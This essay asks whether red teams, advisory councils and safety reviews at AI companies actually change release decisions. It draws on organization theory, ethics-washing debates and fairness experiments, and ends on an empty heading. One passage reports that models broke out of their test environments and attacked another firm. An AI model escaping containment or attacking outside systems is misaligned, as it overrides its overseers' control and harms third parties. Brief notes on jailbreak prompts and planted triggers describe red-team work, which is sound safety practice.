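# Dissent theater: how to tell whether internal challenge at AI companies changes decisions

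## What internal challenge is and when it becomes theater

Internal challenge is the practice of having people test or oppose an organization's plans before it acts on them. AI companies do this mostly around releases, when they pay specialists to attack a new model, ask panels of outsiders for advice, and formally review the evidence about the model's risks. Each is a challenge mechanism, meaning a body or procedure, inside the company or invited in by it, whose stated job is to test or oppose a planned decision. Critics say these mechanisms mostly lend respectability to launches that executives have already decided on, while defenders say they change releases in ways that outsiders seldom see.

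An invented case illustrates the critics' concern. A company has announced that its new assistant will go on sale on a Thursday. On Tuesday its red team, the people assigned to attack the assistant and find its failures, reports that a few ordinary-looking requests make it reveal other customers' documents. The head of product reads the report that evening, asks the engineers for a fix within the month, and keeps the launch date. The company writes in the release notes, "Our dedicated red team tested this product before launch." Suppose also that by Tuesday no finding would have changed the date. Then the sentence in the release notes is true, but a customer who reads it will wrongly believe that the testing had some bearing on whether the product came out.

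That is dissent theater, a challenge mechanism that makes a decision look tested although its findings could not have changed it. The label depends on the supposition about Tuesday. If a worse fault would have stopped the launch, and the executives weighed this one and judged it tolerable, then their decision was tested, even if they decided badly.

"Dissent theater" does not appear to be an established research term. The essay *Ritual Protest and the Theater of Dissent* uses similar wording but describes professionally staged civil disobedience, in which even who will get arrested is chosen in advance. Management scholars use a closer term, "pseudo-participation", which *disappointing and disappearing general faculty meeting*, an essay from the American Association of University Professors, explains as giving employees a false sense of influence over decisions. Dissent theater misleads onlookers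 rather than participants, and the red teamers in the invented case may not be fooled at all.

### The mechanisms and the path of a decision

The term "red team" goes back to Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that the Pentagon later set up training centers where officers learned to challenge assumptions and bring contrarian thinking into planning. Cybersecurity firms then used the term for people who try to break into a network or a building, and the AI industry borrowed it from them. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, found that the AI industry used the term loosely. It often meant writing prompts that get a chatbot around its restrictions, although some large companies also tested for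 theft of the model or hidden triggers planted in it. The change in meaning matters for release decisions because a red team in the AI sense can report a fault in the model but may have no mandate to challenge the launch plan.

An advisory council is a group, usually of outsiders, that gives a company non-binding advice. Its members tend to have expertise the company lacks, such as in psychology or law, and they seldom work with the model directly.

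A safety review is a formal assessment of the evidence about a model's risks before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Risks can arise before the familiar pre-release review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists separate safeguards for three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

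Outside evaluators can also take part in internal challenge as embedded assessors, who work inside a company with agreed access to its models, records and staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired soon after the promise, urged the company to keep it.

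Titles differ between companies, but release decisions follow roughly the same path. Testers, including the red team, report their findings. Safety reviewers compare the findings with whatever limits the company has adopted, then recommend releasing, releasing with restrictions, or waiting. Executives make the decision, and the board of directors or one of its committees oversees them.

How far a finding gets along this path depends a good deal on who holds a veto and who holds an override. A veto is the power to stop a decision, not just advise against it. An override is the power to set aside someone else's veto or recommendation. In the invented case, the head of product didn't need an override because nobody below her held a veto. The launch was a predetermined decision, meaning the company had settled it in practice before the review that was supposed to inform it.

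### Intention or behavior

People who complain of theater are often complaining about motives. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics shortly after announcing it, and the AI researcher Ben Wagner described the council as part of a wider trend of "ethics-washing". He told the Press Herald that this meant pretending to do ethical things for some other end, "like avoiding regulation". Under an intentional definition like this, a review is theater if its sponsors mean it as a show, whereas under a behavioral definition it is theater if it doesn't affect what the company does, regardless of anyone's intent.

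In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) reviewed the scholarly definitions of ethics washing and found a common pattern in which a company signals a commitment to ethics but, depending on the definition, either its intentions or its conduct fall short. They chose the behavioral version, which defines ethics washing as signaling this commitment without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. They don't dismiss intentions, but they want a test for outsiders, and conduct is what outsiders can observe.

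Anyone who has to decide whether a company's review was genuine, such as a director, auditor, regulator, journalist or employee, has further reasons not to rely on motive. Evidence of motive is rare, and even a damning email reveals only what one executive thought, when the launch involved dozens of people with different hopes for the review. Knowing the motive also wouldn't settle whether the review was genuine. Customers are better off with a company that sets up a review purely to placate a regulator but finds that the reviewers can stop a launch than with one that sets up a review out of conviction but schedules it too late to affect the decision.

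The behavioral definition is also hard to apply, because "could not have changed the decision" is a claim about what would have happened if the findings had been different, and nobody observes that either. A launch that goes ahead proves nothing by itself, since a review that finds little should let it proceed. A judge has to rely on indirect evidence, such as when the company committed itself or what became of earlier objections, and the company holds most of that evidence. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics work takes on an obligation to answer critical questions about it in good faith, and that a failure to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing. They accept that further evidence could overturn this inference, and they are right to, because cautious lawyers or disorganization can also produce silence.

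Dissent theater overlaps with ethics washing. It is narrower because it concerns the testing of a particular decision, but it doesn't require a public announcement. The audience may be the company's own board, whose members read in a launch memo that the red team has done its work and ask no further questions.

### Theater in good faith

Suppose everyone in the invented case is honest. The red team started late because the engineers had no finished product until two weeks before the launch. It worked hard and reported what it found. The head of product took the report seriously, but she had already signed contracts with customers who expected delivery on Thursday. She also believed, with some reason, that few people would come across the fault before the engineers fixed it. The employee who wrote the release notes admired the red team and wanted to give it credit. The public still ended up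 with a false belief, because the red team reported its findings after the company had committed to a delivery date.

That order seems to be common. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming of generative AI or work close to it. They report 11 instances of red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and 4 in which it came just before public release. By that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a delayed product, so the interviewees met resistance. Flaws in the basic architecture are the most important for a company to hear about and the most expensive to act on.

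Some of the interviews describe deliberate pressure from managers. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team, the defenders, win to avoid trouble later. Another group found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and its leaders ordered it to stop the attacks. Seventeen interviews, five of them with university researchers, cannot show how often managers pressure their testers, or how often lateness alone undermines the testing. They do make it plausible that both happen, and the release notes could read the same in either case.

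Organization theorists have two terms for the broader pattern, neither of which implies a deliberate scheme. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible structures that a rule or public expectation calls for, whether or not conduct changes. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does.

### Failures that resemble theater

A review can have real power and still be weak. Biddle and colleagues focus mainly on ethics offices that are merely symbolic, by criteria from organization theory, because they lack power over other units. They also describe offices that have power but that a company can still use for ethics washing.

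The under-resourced office acts on its stated values but is too small or too narrow for the company. It might do good work on making models explainable but have no capacity to pursue any other value. In the invented company, this would be a red team of three people whose reports stop launches but who never had time to test how the assistant stores documents.

The selectively committed office follows its principles except when they are inconvenient. For example, the company releases a system without the ethical review its own policy requires when a deadline is close, and the staff involved may sincerely believe the system is safe. The co-opted office is worse. It promotes ethical conduct in some matters while helping to hide or enable misconduct in others. Biddle and colleagues imagine one that ensures researchers obtain informed consent but also covers up wrongdoing that would seriously harm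 the company if exposed.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More staff would help the under-resourced office but not a red team whose reports arrive after the decision. The remedy for selective commitment is strict rules on exceptions, and the remedy for co-optation is to have someone outside the office who can inspect it.

Selective commitment is the hardest of these to tell apart from theater, and on a single launch the two can be the same. If executives have decided to ship a model regardless of what an otherwise powerful office finds, and then mention the office's work in the release notes, the office served as theater for that launch, even if it stopped two others the same year. Evaluators should therefore judge individual decisions first, and judge the office only after looking at a series of them.

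### What is in dispute

The view that these bodies mainly supply cover is persuasive largely because of reports of ignored warnings. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a September 2026 New York Times article republished by DT Next, describes two employees who told executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI took no additional security measures, and its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The episode is evidence that executives set a concern aside, but because the warnings went by email, it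 is weaker evidence that any formal review made the tests look respectable.

Defenders point to influence that leaves little public trace. Much of it would be anticipatory influence, the changes people make before a review because they expect reviewers to object. An engineer who drops a risky feature in March to avoid an argument in June leaves no public record for a journalist to find. Press coverage probably also leans toward failures, since reviewers who lost have more reason to complain publicly than those who won. Korbak and colleagues, writing just after their dismissal, say that until then OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Their account is evidence that staff could speak, but not that speaking changed a release. A decision reversal, meaning a recorded change to the company's plans after a challenge, would be stronger support. Even then, crediting a particular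 body with the change requires knowing who objected and when.

OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotic text can be used to support both views. The company's council of advisers on well-being had strong reservations about the plan. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in March 2026, describes what followed. OpenAI went ahead, and at a meeting in January the council members objected unanimously, warning of emotional dependence and of minors getting access. In March the company postponed the launch, saying that other products had priority, but it still meant to release the feature eventually. People familiar with the matter said that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. A critic can point out that OpenAI had already made its decision when the council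 met, and a defender can point out that the postponement came two months after the unanimous objection, but neither can show from the outside what the objection contributed.

On a third view, the same kind of body can influence decisions at one company and have no effect at another, depending on arrangements that someone with access to the facts can check. This view best suits someone judging a particular case, because they don't have to reach a verdict on the whole industry first. They can check whether the decision was still open when the challenge arrived, who could stop the release and who could overrule the stop, whether there is a record of earlier challenges changing decisions, and what the challengers could see, publish and safely say.

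## Why companies adopt review bodies that may change nothing

A company starts to benefit from a review body as soon as people hear that it exists. Customers, regulators and the company's own directors can see that a safety board has respected members, but few can see how it affected a particular launch. A board that never delays anything may therefore earn the company about as much trust as one that does, without the delays. This is the main argument that review bodies mainly shield companies from criticism. Its opponents accept that the incentive exists, but reply that staff sometimes take such a body more seriously than its founders did, and that researchers who measured the effects of one family of corporate structures found that some worked.

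### Structure as a source of trust

The theory behind the charge dates from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the Stanford University sociologists Meyer and Rowan. They asked why modern organizations have so many departments, programs and procedures when researchers kept finding that these had little to do with people's daily work. They proposed that organizations adopt such structures partly because the people they depend on expect to see them. This added to the standard explanation that formal structure helps managers coordinate complicated work.

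Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion give organizations ready-made ideas of what a proper organization contains. They call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted as rational, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. When safety and pollution became public issues, for example, new professions and programs developed to deal with them, and organizations added matching departments.

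Having the structures that people expect helps protect an organization from accusations of negligence. A No Smoking sign does this for a company even if nobody enforces it. Econometric analyses make a plan look sounder to investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence that they acted prudently. A red-team report could likewise make an AI launch look sounder and help managers defend their decision if it goes wrong. Organizations that conform earn trust, which brings in money and support, so they are more likely to survive whether or not the structures improve their work.

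The structures also interfere with the work, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and different parts of society expect incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan consider several responses, each with a drawback. An organization could refuse the structures, but it would lose support. It could follow every rule rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, but the people who relied on it would lose patience. Admitting that the structures are a formality would destroy the trust they bring, and promising to reform them would concede that the present ones are inadequate.

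Organizations tend to settle on decoupling instead. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at the results. They describe their goals as activities and avoid collecting data that would show whether those activities work. A hospital's job, for example, becomes treating patients, not necessarily curing them. An AI company would be doing something similar if it published the number of hours its red team worked but didn't count the serious faults it fixed before release.

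Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector may discover the gap. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect such organizations to keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. They add that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials and broad evaluations at face value, since trust keeps the relationship more stable than constant checking would. A challenge mechanism is a kind of inspection, so a company may set one up to win trust and then, to protect that trust, prevent it from being used to examine anything too closely.

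All of this can happen without cynicism, because people in a decoupled organization assume their colleagues are doing their jobs and mostly try to do their own. Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether loosely coupled organizations serve society worse than others.

The article is theoretical. It illustrates its propositions with schools, hospitals and bus companies, and suggests how other researchers might test them, for instance by checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. It explains why a company might keep a review body that changes nothing, but does not estimate how many do.

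### When judges accept the structure as proof

Later research traced how one structure, the in-house grievance procedure for discrimination complaints, moved from company policy into law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman began with the vagueness of US civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. Employers could therefore demonstrate compliance by creating offices and procedures. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described how the law then changes in response to these structures.

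Edelman and her colleagues argued that organizations help make the law they then obey, whereas most accounts treat law as imposed from outside. In their account, when employers face a vague legal duty, personnel professionals promote a remedy modeled on the public legal system, such as a grievance procedure with a complaint, a hearing and a decision. Employers adopt it to reduce their costs and to symbolize compliance. As the practice spreads, judges come to see it as a mark of a fair employer and give it weight when an employee sues. The procedure then makes commercial sense even for an employer who introduced it as a gesture, because it offers real protection in court. All this can happen without anyone establishing that employees with complaints are treated more fairly.

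The evidence comes from a case study in which the three sociologists traced grievance procedures through personnel journals, court decisions and employers' own practice. They found that personnel writers were recommending the procedures as legal protection before the courts had given them much weight. The US Supreme Court gave them more weight in 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Under those rulings, an employer can defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the means it provided.

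One remedy in one country shows that the sequence can happen, but not how often. A judge's deference to a procedure also doesn't prove that the procedure is useless to employees, since it can help them while protecting the employer. But the case does establish a risk for anyone who writes rules about AI. If courts or regulators accept the existence of a red team as evidence of reasonable care, every company will have a strong reason to employ one and little additional reason to let it delay a launch.

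### The same charge against AI ethics

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies could use talk of ethics as an alternative to binding rules, a complaint known as ethics washing that he applied to Google's council a year later. One of his 2018 examples, which appears in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, comes from a conference panel that year. A member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but avoided any responsibility for a scandal in which the laboratory had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She treated that as the British government's fault.

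Wagner writes about the panel as a critic and describes how an ethics team spoke in public. The team might have challenged engineers in private. Still, the example shows how easily people whose job is to question a company can end up vouching for it.

Wagner thought ethical initiatives could be serious, and he proposed criteria for those that are. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, submit to independent oversight, and make clear how it reaches its decisions. It should keep to a stable list of standards and be able to justify its choice of them. He also wanted companies to explain how their ethical commitments relate to the law, and not to offer ethics as a replacement for fundamental rights.

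The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI. In a 2019 newspaper essay, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he accused the group's process of serving industry. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. The published guidelines contained no red lines. Metzinger may not be impartial, since he lost the argument, and the group advised public officials, not a company. But readers can compare what he asked for with what the group published, which they can't do for most complaints of ethics washing.

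Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted much of this. She wrote that people had used the word "ethics" to promote deregulation and self-regulation, so that it increasingly suggested a shallow appearance of good behavior. But she also criticized what she called ethics bashing, the reaction in which critics dismiss moral reasoning itself as public relations. Her warning applies to internal challenge too. Critics who complain that a red team was only for show need some idea of what a serious one would have done, and if they regard every review as theater, they give companies no reason to improve their reviews.

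Interview research also counts against wholesale dismissal. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms differed considerably in how they used ethics. Such interviews are better evidence of what companies think ethics is for than of what it changed, but the differences in purpose are a reason to expect that the effects vary too.

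### When people take the ceremony seriously

Meyer and Rowan's theory allows for a structure adopted as a formality to become more than that. An organization that creates an office for show still has to give it a name, a stated purpose and some staff, and the staff may take that purpose seriously. András Tilcsik described such a case in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency's leaders had adopted a formal budgeting method without really using it. To keep up the appearance, they brought in people with the right training, who turned out to believe in the method. As these people grew in number and influence, the agency began to follow it.

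Pressure can also come from above. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett describes an American elementary school where accountability was a principle that seldom affected what happened in classrooms until a new principal began to enforce it. Teachers who had organized their work around their autonomy were deeply upset, and the school went through a period of turmoil.

Both are single cases from the public sector, so neither shows how often a formality becomes a real check, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that a body's origins determine its later influence. An AI company that wants a safety board to look credible has to recruit people with reputations in safety, who may insist on reading the evidence, or resign publicly if they can't. The company can instead look for agreeable experts. Hallett's school also suggests that colleagues who were comfortable with a ceremonial review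 may fight a real one.

### Evidence from diversity programs

The most useful numbers come from outside AI. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined whether American employers' programs to bring more women and Black people into management changed who became a manager. Employers were citing these programs to defend themselves in court, and in many cases judges accepted them as good-faith efforts without hard evidence that they worked. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly saw reasons to suspect that some employers wanted the programs only for appearances or for protection from liability.

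They combined the annual workforce reports that employers must file with the US government with a survey of each workplace's personnel practices. The sample covered 708 private-sector workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with 25 years of data for the typical workplace. They compared the makeup of each workplace's management before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for nationwide trends and many changes within the workplace, such as its size. Because this method compares each workplace with itself, the results can't simply reflect some employers having always cared more than others.

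The programs were of three types. The first made a person or group responsible for progress, through a committee drawn from several departments, full-time diversity staff, or an affirmative action plan with annual goals and an officer to pursue them. The second tried to reduce managers' bias by training them or evaluating them on diversity. The third offered women and minority employees mentors or networks. The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted the program. The odds are the share of managers from the group divided by the share from outside it.

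| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

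Committees and dedicated staff were the only measures followed by gains for all three groups. The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because many of the starting points were low. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were Black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and the share who were white women rose from 23 to about 26 percent.

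The measures that worked best were not the most widely adopted. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had adopted diversity training, while 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff. This roughly fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, since a company can offer training to every manager without making anyone responsible for changing how it hires and promotes. Popular programs often did little, but the field as a whole was not just for show.

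Training and the other weaker programs worked somewhat better, for at least some groups, in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results. Outside pressure also mattered, at least when it involved enforcement. Kalev and colleagues detected no direct benefit from signing a federal contract, which brought an employer under the government's affirmative action rules. But the odds for both white women and Black men rose about 8 percent after a federal review of the employer's compliance.

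Kalev and colleagues also looked at the earliest adopters separately and found that the programs worked no better for them. Some scholars suppose that the first employers to adopt a practice are the most committed to it, while later adopters are following a fashion. Early adoption is a crude sign of sincerity, but the result fits the view that employers' arrangements matter more than their reasons for introducing them.

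Kim, Kalev and Dobbin argued that the ineffective programs failed because they treated managers as the source of the problem, whereas recruitment initiatives and diversity task forces worked because they involved managers in finding solutions. An AI company might take this as a reason to put product managers on its review committee, but there is a risk that they would be judging their own launch.

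The comparison with AI has limits. A diversity committee works toward its goal over years and can succeed by persuading one department at a time, while a safety review may have to stop a particular product in a particular week, against the wishes of the people who run the company. The study was also possible only because employers had to report the same counts to the government every year. Nobody has comparable records of the faults reviewers found in AI releases and what the companies did about them.

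### What the theory predicts for AI companies

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders demand a structure but cannot easily judge its results. They contrast cars with high school graduates. A customer can inspect a car and a government can ban it, but it is much harder to show that a diploma certifies nothing. An AI model resembles both. Customers will notice within days if an assistant keeps losing their files, but they may need years to find out whether it makes lonely people more isolated. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go untested until the catastrophe happens. If the theory is right, a company's reviews of ordinary defects should affect its launches more than its reviews of slow or rare harms do, even if the same people conduct both.

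Vague duties should make this worse. A requirement to test a model "adequately" encourages the sequence that Edelman and her colleagues described, with safety specialists in place of personnel managers. OpenAI has proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. If a government adopted this proposal without specifying what evidence should halt a run, companies could comply just by writing good documents. The theory also predicts that companies under the same public pressure will end up with similar-looking review bodies with very different levels of influence, so an outsider would learn little from comparing their organization charts.

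Many challengers also depend on the company for their pay. A company can renew the contracts of testers who raise few objections, and employees can work out what their managers want to hear, as the Chinese red teamer did when his boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win. But the theory doesn't depend on payment. Meyer and Rowan expected outside bodies, such as trustees and accrediting agencies, to accept appearances too. Moving reviewers off the payroll would remove one source of pressure, but it wouldn't give them a reason or the means to look more closely.

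A theory like this can become impossible to refute. A critic can call a review a ceremony if it changes nothing, and call the delay a small sacrifice for appearances if it postpones a launch. Critics can avoid this by deciding in advance what would count as evidence against the theory. The best evidence would be a series of launches in which one company released models on schedule after minor findings and changed or postponed them after grave ones, even when the delay was expensive and nobody outside knew the reason. Concern for appearances would not explain that pattern well, because a company earns no public trust from a sacrifice it keeps secret. The theory would also be weaker if companies volunteered records of the recommendations they had rejected and let outsiders examine them, because Meyer and Rowan expect organizations that depend on appearances to avoid that kind of inspection.

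## How being heard without influence wins acceptance

An employee who argues against a launch and loses may still feel that the company treated her fairly, as long as someone listened to her first. Meyer and Rowan's theory mostly concerns outsiders, who trust a structure because they can't see how well it works. Research on fairness suggests that people who take part in a decision can also accept it for reasons that have little to do with whether they influenced it. Research on group discussion also suggests that hearing an objection can leave the deciders more attached to their plan.

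Psychologists distinguish distributive justice, the fairness of what people receive, from procedural justice, the fairness of the process that decides it. They call a chance to give one's views on the decision "voice". People generally rate a procedure with voice as fairer than one without it. The instrumental explanation is that they expect speaking up to get them a better result. A rival explanation is that they value being heard in itself, perhaps because it shows respect.

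If people value being heard partly for its own sake, a company can win some acceptance just by listening politely. Under the instrumental explanation alone, it would have to give its staff some influence or fool them into thinking they had it.

### Speaking before and after the decision

In most real decisions the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because anyone who speaks beforehand might have affected the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated them in an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task, and the experimenter set a goal for it. Some students gave their views before the experimenter settled on the goal, some only afterward, and some had no chance to give them. The students then rated the fairness of the procedure.

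Students who spoke before the experimenter set the goal rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke only afterward still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control over the decision explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Students who received relevant facts about the task also rated the procedure as fairer.

The students who spoke afterward matter most for understanding dissent theater because they got a hearing but no chance to change the goal. Any approval they showed beyond that of the silent students therefore reflects the effect of being heard without influence. Students who spoke beforehand had both a hearing and a chance to change the goal, so their approval could be a response to either. How much more they approved than the students who spoke afterward shows, roughly, what the chance of influence adds.

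The red team that reported two days before a fixed launch date was in much the same position as the students who spoke after their goal was set, except that the students knew it had been set. Red teamers may not know that executives have already settled the date, in which case they would probably react more like the students who spoke beforehand. A company that doesn't disclose the order of events could then get the larger benefit without giving the red team any influence, at least until somebody finds out.

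*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) still defends the instrumental explanation, arguing that having a say leads people to expect the result they want. That doesn't easily account for the students who spoke after the goal was final. But it does suggest that holding a hearing earlier, while the decision still looks open, is risky for the company, because it raises hopes that the company may then disappoint.

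When a company hears objections but doesn't act on them, the people it most needs to placate are those who hoped to change the decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 samples and found that the perceived fairness of a procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad for them. They also cite evidence that people judge a particular result mainly by the fairness of the outcome, but judge the institution behind it mainly by the fairness of the procedure. An engineer who thinks a launch is a mistake may still think so after a respectful meeting, but the meeting can preserve her trust in the company.

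### When people see through the exercise

Voice can also make people feel worse treated. In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), the psychologist Robert Folger reported an experiment in which participants received unfair pay over several rounds. Some could tell the person dividing the money what they thought of the division, and others could not. Those who had spoken felt better treated than those who had been silent when the pay improved, but worse treated when it stayed unfair. Researchers later called the second result the frustration effect.

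Folger's later paper, *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace* (1987), helps explain the reversal. He argues that people resent an outcome most when they can imagine a better one and believe that someone's improper conduct prevented it. He borrows an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two travelers share a limousine and reach the airport half an hour late. The first learns that his flight left on time, and the second that his flight was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people who read the story, 96 percent thought the second traveler would be more upset. If the limousine was late because the driver took a wrong turn, the second traveler also has someone to blame.

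Folger describes an experiment in which participants competed for a reward under an unfair scoring procedure and lost. Some learned that they would have won under a fair procedure, and others that they would have lost anyway. Those who would have won were significantly more resentful, although the unfairness was the same.

This makes staff anger a poor way to detect dissent theater. Suppose a red team discovers that executives had fixed the launch date before testing began. If the testers found a fault that an honest review would have caught, they have good reason to be furious. If they found nothing serious, they may not mind, because the product would have gone out on the same day. But the review could not have stopped the launch in either case.

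Folger also proposes that people judge a procedure by the results it usually produces, more than by any single result. Losing one argument is compatible with a fair review, but a long run of losses is harder to reconcile with one, especially if the objections were strong.

In the workplace, inviting opinions without intending to consider them is called "pseudo voice". At a Dutch healthcare institution, 137 employees rated their opportunity to give their views, how far their manager disregarded those views, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict their team had. Employees with more opportunity generally spoke up more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. But the link between opportunity and speaking up was weaker where managers seemed to disregard what they heard. Above a fairly modest level of disregard, the associated reduction in conflict was no longer statistically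 detectable.

These ratings show that an opportunity to speak loses its benefits when managers ignore what people say, but not that a sham hearing is worse than no hearing. Employees rated their managers' disregard at only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so few of them can have felt badly deceived. The survey was also conducted only once, and employees in quarrelsome teams may have judged their managers more harshly.

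Employees may also overlook some of the pretense. Fourteen managers at the same institution rated their own disregard at 2.5 on average, higher than the 2.1 that employees perceived. The sample of managers is small, but they have little reason to exaggerate this fault.

Whether people respond with acceptance or hostility seems to depend on whether they conclude that the listener was pretending. The students who spoke after the goal was final had no reason to think so, because the experimenter didn't claim that their views would change it, and they spoke only once. Folger's participants saw the same unfair division round after round. No experiment varied both honesty and repetition, so this is an inference from comparing the studies. If it's right, a company can openly say that a decision is final, ask for comments anyway, and lose little goodwill. Presenting a final decision as open would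 be riskier, and the risk would grow with each launch.

Doubt grows faster inside the company than outside, because a tester who has worked on six releases can compare what she reported with what shipped, while a customer sees only a sentence in the release notes, much the same each time. Dissent theater is therefore likely to keep persuading the public long after it stops persuading the employees who take part in it.

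### Assigned and authentic dissent

Executives also need reassurance that their plan is sound. Many organizations try to test the plan by assigning someone to argue against it. This practice, devil's advocacy, is named after the Catholic Church official who, from 1587, argued against candidates for sainthood.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people could get the benefits of disagreement from someone playing a role. She describes her first test of this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options rose in steps of $75,000 to more than $525,000, and everyone initially favored less than $150,000.

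The participants did not know that all the messages they saw from one another came from a script. Some saw only agreement, while others saw one group member argue for a high sum. Still others saw the same arguments but understood that the experimenter had asked this member to play devil's advocate. Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Participants who faced disagreement they believed was real had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. They had heard every argument against it but seem to have responded by rehearsing their replies.

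A possible explanation was that the group didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every group that had a dissenter. Some groups believed that she simply disagreed with them. The rest knew that she was playing an assigned role, but differed in what they knew about her real opinion:

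| What the group believed about the dissenter | Effect on solutions |
|---|---|
| She disagreed, and nobody had asked her to | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Assigned role, real opinion unknown | No clear benefit |
| Assigned role, really agreed with the majority | No clear benefit |
| Assigned role, really believed her objections | No clear benefit |

In the last row, the dissenter said exactly what the authentic dissenter said, and the group knew she meant it. Surprisingly, asking her to say it was enough to remove the benefit.

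The "authentic" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script. Nemeth and colleagues varied what the group believed about her, not whether she was sincere. The usual lesson for companies, to hire people who really disagree, may therefore not be enough. A red teamer may be completely sincere and still have little effect on executives who think she objects because she is paid to.

Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. In Spirituality & Health, she counts red teaming, as the scholars Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend it, among the stronger versions of the devil's advocate, but says that such methods often lack authenticity. Her criticism applies only partly to AI red teams. The dissenter in her experiments had only arguments, but a tester who gets an assistant to reveal another customer's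 documents can demonstrate the failure on the spot, and the evidence holds whether or not anyone thinks she is sincere. When the risk is a matter of judgment, as with the emotional dependence that OpenAI's well-being council warned about, executives can more easily discount an objection as part of the objector's job.

Nemeth approves of some assigned criticism. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then face questions about it. She likens this to authentic dissent, but she doesn't compare the firm with others that skip the exercise.

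### The official dissenters on Vietnam

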